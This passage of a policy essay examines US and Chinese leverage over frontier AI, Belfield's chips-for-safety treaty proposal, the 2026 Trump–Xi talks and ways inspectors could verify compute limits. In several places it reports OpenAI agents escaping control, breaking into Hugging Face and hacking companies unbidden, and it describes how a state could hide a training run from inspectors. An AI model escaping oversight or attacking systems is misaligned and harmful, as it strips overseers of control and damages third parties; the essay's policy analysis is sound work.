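The main reason to follow Washington is access to computing power and to the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They also cite estimates that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Over three years it would grow

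2³ = 8 times at the slower rate, or 3.5³ ≈ 43 times at the faster one.

A country that can barely afford to train a frontier model today would be far behind in 2029 unless its budget grew as quickly as the cost of frontier training. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control how they run and use AI on their own territory but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

The 90 percent figure includes China, so it overstates Washington's leverage. A government that dislikes American conditions can turn to China instead, though China has far less computing power to share.

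Its decision can be put as a simple inequality. A government gains from following if

rV > C + pR.

Following an American rule makes sense for a government if rV > C + pR, where V is the value of American technology over the best alternative, r is the chance that access to it lasts, C is the cost of obeying the rule, p is the chance that China retaliates, and R is the damage if it does. Suppose V is 10, C is 2, p is 30 percent and R is 10. The right-hand side is then 5, so the government should follow if it thinks access is more than 50 percent likely to last. If a good free Chinese model cuts V to 6, the government needs to be more than 83 percent confident. Any penalty that Washington would impose for refusing is added to the left-hand side, because it makes following more attractive.

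American policy has lowered r. The Diffusion Rule sorted friendly countries into tiers and was withdrawn within four months, and the June 2026 model shutdown cut off allies without warning. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said at an event reported by Axios that the whole industry was waiting for a more coherent policy. Saif Khan expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

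Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guaranteed access to American models, keep open-weight models in reserve, and pool computing power with their neighbours. A treaty guarantee would raise r, and Washington could ask for safety rules in return. An informal promise would be less reliable, since a new administration could drop it as easily as the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule.

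Washington and its partners can also reduce R by sharing the damage from Chinese retaliation. In June 2026 the G7's leaders planned to cooperate more closely on stockpiling and recycling critical minerals, according to TechRepublic. Canada had already announced 26 investments and other measures meant to enable $6.4 billion in mineral projects. Japan would have less to fear from adopting an American rule if it could draw on a common stockpile after China cut off supplies, but the G7's plans are still at an early stage.

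### China's offer to developing countries

China is also trying to spread its own rules. Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, identify three ways it does so.

China is active in the bodies that write technical standards. Chinese authorities reported making 505 proposals to the two main international standards organisations in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet. These proposals may not be adopted, and Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China is mainly trying to raise its numbers.

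China also offers agreements to groups of developing countries. In 2025 it agreed with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to launch an AI safety network in 2026. It has opened an AI cooperation centre with the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa, and has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia.

Wong and Fedasiuk think the bundling of rules with infrastructure matters most. Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, an average of about $200 million per country. A ministry that already uses Chinese equipment and advisers may find it convenient to adopt Chinese-style regulation too.

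Some of that regulation concerns political control. One Chinese standard tells developers to sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. The category includes material the Communist Party finds unwelcome. If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to make a special version, censor their models or leave those markets. Google faced that choice over its Chinese search engine and left in 2010.

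It is unclear how far this has gone. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's efforts may be more show than substance, and a country can download Qwen without adopting Chinese law. Many governments also join both sides' groups. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica. But China's agreements at least address what poorer countries want, such as training, data centres and a say in decisions. Wong and Fedasiuk criticise the Trump administration for avoiding international bodies and relying on export controls, which do nothing to determine who writes the rules in markets where China is already selling.

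### Chips in return for safety rules

Pax Silica has members and chips but no safety duties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system that would combine all three. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, dated the paper September 2024 and released it online in July 2025. The plan would work in stages:

1. Each member regulates its own frontier developers. It starts by requiring notice of large training runs and can later add risk assessments, audits of data centres and independent tests before release.
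2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, brings these national systems into line and checks that they work.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with a certified system may import the most advanced chips. A registry gives each chip a unique identity, and inspectors carry out random audits.

Belfield adds that the United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models together in a joint public-private project, under heavy security.

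AI may be easier to control than nuclear materials in some respects. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training also happens at a few huge sites, so an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so joining would require little more than passing a law and accepting inspections of their data centres. In return they would get reliable access to chips. Their membership would help by stopping developers from moving to a country with no rules. This arrangement would also be fairer than the Diffusion Rule, which favoured a fixed list of close allies. Under Belfield's test, Poland could qualify by regulating AI well.

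Belfield's plan assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that controlling chips would achieve much less if that stopped being true, if developers found much more efficient methods, or if they learned to train models across many scattered sites. Lancieri and colleagues already expect the main bottleneck to move from computing power to high-quality data. Belfield also warns that building the institutions may take years or decades, whereas the proposals to slow AI development concern the next few years.

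Evidence since 2024 only partly supports the central assumption. Moonshot expects to release major models half as often if it loses its rented chips, so computing power still matters for training. But anyone can run Moonshot's published model on about 35 chips, few enough that they would probably not appear in any registry of frontier data centres. Belfield's agreement could limit who trains the next dangerous model, but it would do much less about existing ones.

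The plan also requires the United States to do things it has so far avoided. It would need a national system that could be certified, and no federal law yet provides one. It would have to let an international agency influence who may buy Nvidia's chips, though presidents have used those sales as leverage in trade talks. And it would have to refuse a rich buyer that failed certification, even if Huawei was ready to supply that buyer instead.

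A smaller version would fit inside Pax Silica. The Carnegie Endowment article notes that the group's promise of access to American technology does not "yet" carry a licensing requirement. Washington could add one modest condition, such as notice of any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, and guarantee chip supplies for several years to members that accepted it. Few members have a company that trains models that large, so most would give up almost nothing.

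## Would China join, and could compliance be checked?

China is unlikely to obey American AI rules, but it has its own rules and says it wants international cooperation on AI safety. In 2026 its leader agreed with President Trump on the general principle that humans should control AI, but the two governments have not agreed on any limit that an inspector could check. If they did, inspectors could begin by counting chips in data centres that each side had declared. Inspectors would need less access if chips could report how their owners use them, but such chips are years away.

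### Obeying American rules

A Chinese developer that cannot buy American chips on any terms has no reason to run American safety tests. The H200 is a partial exception, because China can buy it under licence, with conditions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s as it tries to build its own chips. The conditions may not be why orders are low, but a country that hardly wants the chips is unlikely to accept stricter conditions to get them.

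Beijing can also resist through law, since Chinese law has let it forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions it considers unjustified since 2021. The government says each country should choose its own way of regulating AI. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, opposes imposing a single regulatory template on everyone.

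American pressure might also make Chinese models harder to control. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University quoted by its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that Chinese developers would compete through a worldwide open-source ecosystem rather than keep trying to catch up with closed American models. Chinese companies have already been moving in that direction, so the pressure would probably speed up the change more than cause it.

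### China's own rules

China began regulating AI services before the United States did. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

These rules mostly govern a model's output to the public. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents. They also do not limit how a company uses a new model to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period would restrict.

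China has started to address loss of control separately. In 2024 a national standards committee published a voluntary framework, revised in 2025, that includes it among the risks of AI. Chinese researchers have also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the British AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment but says the association faces substantial challenges at home.

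A general AI law has been on the Chinese government's agenda since 2023. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 rules leave out, but the promise is too general to tell whether they will.

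If China adopts such standards, its rules could become similar to US rules without any agreement between the two governments. American developers would then lose less by following US rules. But neither government would know whether the other enforced its law, and either could change its own without notice.

### How Chinese officials write about loss of control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published its most alarming essay on AI so far, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. 青原 adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

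jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* prints little that the leadership would object to. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

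钟言 (2026) wrote an earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It says that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and it blames the accident on America's weak attention to safety. It asks leading companies to develop AI prudently and set clear limits on what agents may decide, but says that refusing to develop or use AI is not the answer. A Chinese official could hold all these views and still reject a limit on the speed of development.

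Chinese companies show little sign of wanting such a limit either. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but think much less about AI that far exceeds them. American laboratories are pursuing self-improvement too, so Chinese companies' interest in it is not evidence that they are more reckless.

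Chinese officials propose modest cooperation at first. A commentary on 求是网 suggests building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would limit a training run. The commentary does support safety "red lines" and long-term talks on autonomous weapons, and it calls for the work to go through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries founded that organisation in July 2026. Beijing would presumably accept a rule more easily there than in an American group like Pax Silica, even if the text were the same.

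### What Trump and Xi settled in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their AI talks began at the Beijing summit in May, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the model's hacking abilities frightened American officials into opening a dialogue. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first did not issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

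In September, the two sides reached a more definite agreement in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese servers, Washington could use the incident channel to quickly tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, but the channel does not oblige anyone to prevent such accidents.

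Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions, testing standards or an agreement by Trump.

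Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He told NBC News that guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

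The military principle has a precedent in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Both commitments are hard to check, because an officer who takes two seconds to approve whatever the software recommends still counts as a human involved in the decision.

The meetings produced no limits on training, no required safety tests, no inspections and no penalties. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two leaders also have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.

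### Reasons to doubt a Chinese promise

China's record on its recent trade promises is uneven. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on buying $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also said that rare-earth deliveries were too low. The Americans made these complaints during a negotiation, but the trade data described earlier support the one about rare earths. Washington could make such complaints because customs officers count shipments, and an AI agreement would need equivalent records.

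Beijing has also interrupted talks on shared problems to protest other disputes. It broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. If it treated an AI agreement the same way, inspections could stop during a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would most want to know what the other was doing.

Local companies may break rules that the central government intends to keep. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising again, although governments had agreed to end its production by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen by 2019. The case shows that outside monitoring can expose local cheating and get Beijing to act. Frontier AI developers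 are far fewer and better known than foam factories, so they would find it harder to cheat without Beijing's knowledge, though they might still cheat with its approval.

Some Chinese officials fear that American laboratories use safety to control the technology, or that sharing safety data would expose Chinese secrets, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says there that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of any deal that could keep the country in second place. A freeze at today's level of ability would keep it there, because American models are ahead.

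Export controls add to the distrust. Without naming countries, 青原 blames export controls and "small circles" outside the United Nations for a loss of trust that has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that American pressure on China is undermining a global safety framework. The complaint serves Beijing's interests, since it would want the chips whether or not it cared about safety. But Washington can't easily argue that a shared limit is meant to protect everyone while it tries to keep China behind.

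The United States might not be a reliable partner either. It left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Chatham House thinks enforceable AI agreements are currently politically impossible for both the United States and China. In its view, Washington sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could do so by law, and China could not let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods.

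### The case for a shared interest

Neither the US nor China would benefit from an AI system it could not control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce the risk of accidental war, although each expected the other to remain an enemy. Perry World House draws a parallel with frontier AI, where an accident or a terrorist's misuse could hurt both countries. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues similarly for a deal because unchecked escalation by either side could endanger global security.

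Events in 2026 have made the danger less hypothetical. 青原 mentions the use of AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities, and OpenAI's escaped agents hacked other companies without anyone ordering them to. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, but it advised readers not to expect a slowdown.

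China and the United States share an interest in avoiding disaster, but they may differ on how much they would give up to avoid it. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent may accept it for a decisive lead, while one that puts it at 30 percent probably would not. This was less of a problem with nuclear weapons, because everyone knew what they did. Experts disagree about the chance of losing control of AI, and Chinese and American leaders may not believe each other's stated fears.

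The easiest agreements to reach would weaken neither side's competitive position. For example, China and the United States could warn each other about escaped AI agents or exchange methods for testing whether a model resists being shut down. Limits on training would require much more trust or much better ways to check compliance.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other's chips, training runs and model tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods that use computer hardware. The table draws on both papers.

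| Method | What it can detect | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Chips that someone has added or removed | Undeclared sites | Could begin at once if governments allow access |
| Registering chips at the factory | Chips that go missing from the supply chain | Older chips, and factories outside the scheme | Needs an early start and the manufacturers' help |
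| Power and infrared monitoring | Large undeclared computing sites | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing | Ready for rough detection |
| Classifying work by its use of power and networks | Training hidden among other jobs | Nobody has tested it properly against disguise | Ready where operators cooperate |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved to another country | A stolen digital key could fake the location | Needs more secure chips |
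| Chips that measure or limit their own use | Training above an agreed limit | Tampering, and older chips without the feature | Needs research and development |

Ansari finds that the verification methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of work, but add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips in person, without relying on data reported by the chips.

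Counting chips also addresses part of Chatham House's objection, because an inspector can do it without seeing a model's weights. Cameras could show whether chips left the building between visits. But a count does not show whether the operator uses the chips to serve customers or to train a more powerful model.

#### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check compliance. Each data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that too little computing time is left over for a secret training run.

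An example shows how thorough they would have to be. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, a common legal threshold, would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A country with a million H100s has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use only 0.8 percent of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the country's computing time to rule it out. A limit ten times as high would be much easier to check, because inspectors could leave almost 8 percent unexplained.

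To confirm the records, inspectors could rerun some of the work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which does not exist yet. They could also use software to classify the work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate. Suppose a classifier is right 95 percent of the time for every kind of work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs. It would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, and each false alarm could become a diplomatic dispute.

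#### Finding undeclared sites

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so inspectors can look for unusual power use or for hot buildings in infrared images. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, completing the example run in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, a large industrial load. A cheater could spread the run over a year and use about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be easier to hide among factories. It could also divide the work among several sites. Taking a year would reduce the benefit of cheating, because rivals would improve their models in the meantime.

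Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. They also consider whistleblower programmes and interviews effective, since a large training run involves many engineers. Both countries would have to promise to protect people who reported their own government, which would be hard for Beijing to promise or for Washington to believe.

#### Limiting what chips can do

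A simpler measure would restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second, enough for about 250,000 tokens of text. To train a model with a trillion parameters across several groups, the chips would have to exchange updates of about two terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. One exchange would take

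2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut this to less than six hours, and some training methods exchange updates less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers could introduce this measure with small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to read any code.

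On-chip metering is more ambitious. In one design Ansari describes, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that stop the chip from working once its owner has used up a permitted amount of computing. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. The harder problems are that nobody has built a working prototype and that the chip's owner would have years to look for a way around the blocks.

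Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering can be detected. International nuclear inspectors seal equipment so they can tell if someone has opened it. A chip that showed clear signs of tampering would give the other country grounds to demand an explanation. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If companies started now, the chips would become common between 2032 and 2034.

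Even a perfect meter would not show whether a model is safe. Inspectors could test a model inside a protected part of a chip, which would keep the model secret from them and their questions secret from the model's owner. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is still at an early stage, so inspectors might be sure they had tested the right model and still miss a dangerous ability.

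### Chips made in China

A registry that began at TSMC could cover nearly all of Nvidia's new chips, but it would miss Chinese ones. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. Even if each did only half as much work as an H100, together they could complete nearly 40 training runs a year of the size in the example. Smuggled chips and those that China bought before the registry began would add to that capacity.

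A registry would therefore need inspectors at SMIC's and Huawei's factories, and only Beijing can let them in. China would probably ask for the same access to American data centres and perhaps to TSMC. Tighter US controls on TSMC would not remove the need for Beijing's permission, because those controls do not apply to wafers that SMIC makes.

Export controls have mixed effects on verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping AI chips in fewer countries reduces how many governments have to take part. But the controls also encourage China to build chips that allied factories can't track. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers is ending, and that it may last only about as long as it takes to develop the hardware for a treaty.

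### Could mutual dependence enforce a deal?

No court could force China or the United States to keep an AI agreement. Each would have to expect to lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. Both countries need supplies from each other, and losing them could outweigh the gain.

A simple illustration shows when this would work. Suppose a government that breaks the deal gains g once, and then loses L in every later period because the other country cuts off supplies. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period, so that with d = 0.8 a loss next year matters 80 percent as much as the same loss today. The later losses add up to

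Ld + Ld² + Ld³ + … = L × d ÷ (1 − d).

Breaking the deal pays only if g is larger than this sum. With g = 10, L = 4 and d = 0.8, the sum is 16 and the deal holds. If new suppliers halve L, the sum is 8 and the deal fails. The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation, with a gain of 10 from cheating | Later losses | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|
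| Starting point | 16 | Yes |
| New suppliers halve the loss | 8 | No |
| The government cares less about the future (d = 0.7) | 9.3 | No |
| The other side detects only half of all breaches | 8 | No |
| A stockpile delays the losses by two periods | 10.2 | Just |
| A stockpile delays the losses by three periods | 8.2 | No |

The model assumes that the other side notices a breach immediately (except in the row on detection) and cuts off supplies for good, and that cheating brings only a one-time gain. Each assumption is doubtful for AI. A secret training run might go unnoticed for a year. If it gave one country a lasting lead, the gain g could be far larger than any loss of trade. A government that expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years may care little about gallium supplies after that.

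The threat also has to be believable. A complete cut-off would reduce sales for a country's own exporters, so its government might overlook a small breach. A threat to stop approving new exports would be easier to believe because those exporters would lose fewer sales, but it would also do less damage.

A penalty must also depend on whether a country complies. The United States already denies China its best chips, so China would not lose access to them by breaking an AI agreement. To use those chips as an incentive, Washington would first have to sell China some, which would help Chinese developers catch up. It could instead offer a smaller benefit, such as permission to rent monitored chips abroad, and withdraw it after a breach. China has a similar problem with yttrium and gallium. Restricting them over tariffs or Taiwan leaves it with less to withhold if the United States breaks a promise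 about AI.

Policies that reduce dependence also weaken this form of enforcement. When the United States builds its own refineries, China has less power to coerce Washington over tariffs, but also less power to punish it for breaking an AI deal, so Chinese leaders would have less reason to trust an American promise. Likewise, when China replaces American chips and tools, it becomes less vulnerable to American pressure, and American leaders would have less reason to trust a Chinese promise.

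Neither government is likely to stay vulnerable for the sake of a possible treaty, and China has already used its minerals in disputes unrelated to AI. But governments can protect themselves without removing all the leverage. In the illustration, the deal still holds with a stockpile that lasts two periods. A moderate reserve of gallium or yttrium could supply American companies through a short tariff dispute, while a permanent cut-off would still hurt them. New refineries large enough to replace China entirely would remove that penalty.

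The two countries could also stay partly dependent on each other. Optical transceivers might serve this purpose, because American data centres need transceivers assembled in China and the Chinese assemblers need American chips. Such ties would have to last until governments could rely on better verification. By the dates given above, hardware that meters computing could be common in the early 2030s, about when RUSI expects China's advantage in rare earths to begin to fade. A deal before then would have to rely mostly on inspectors.
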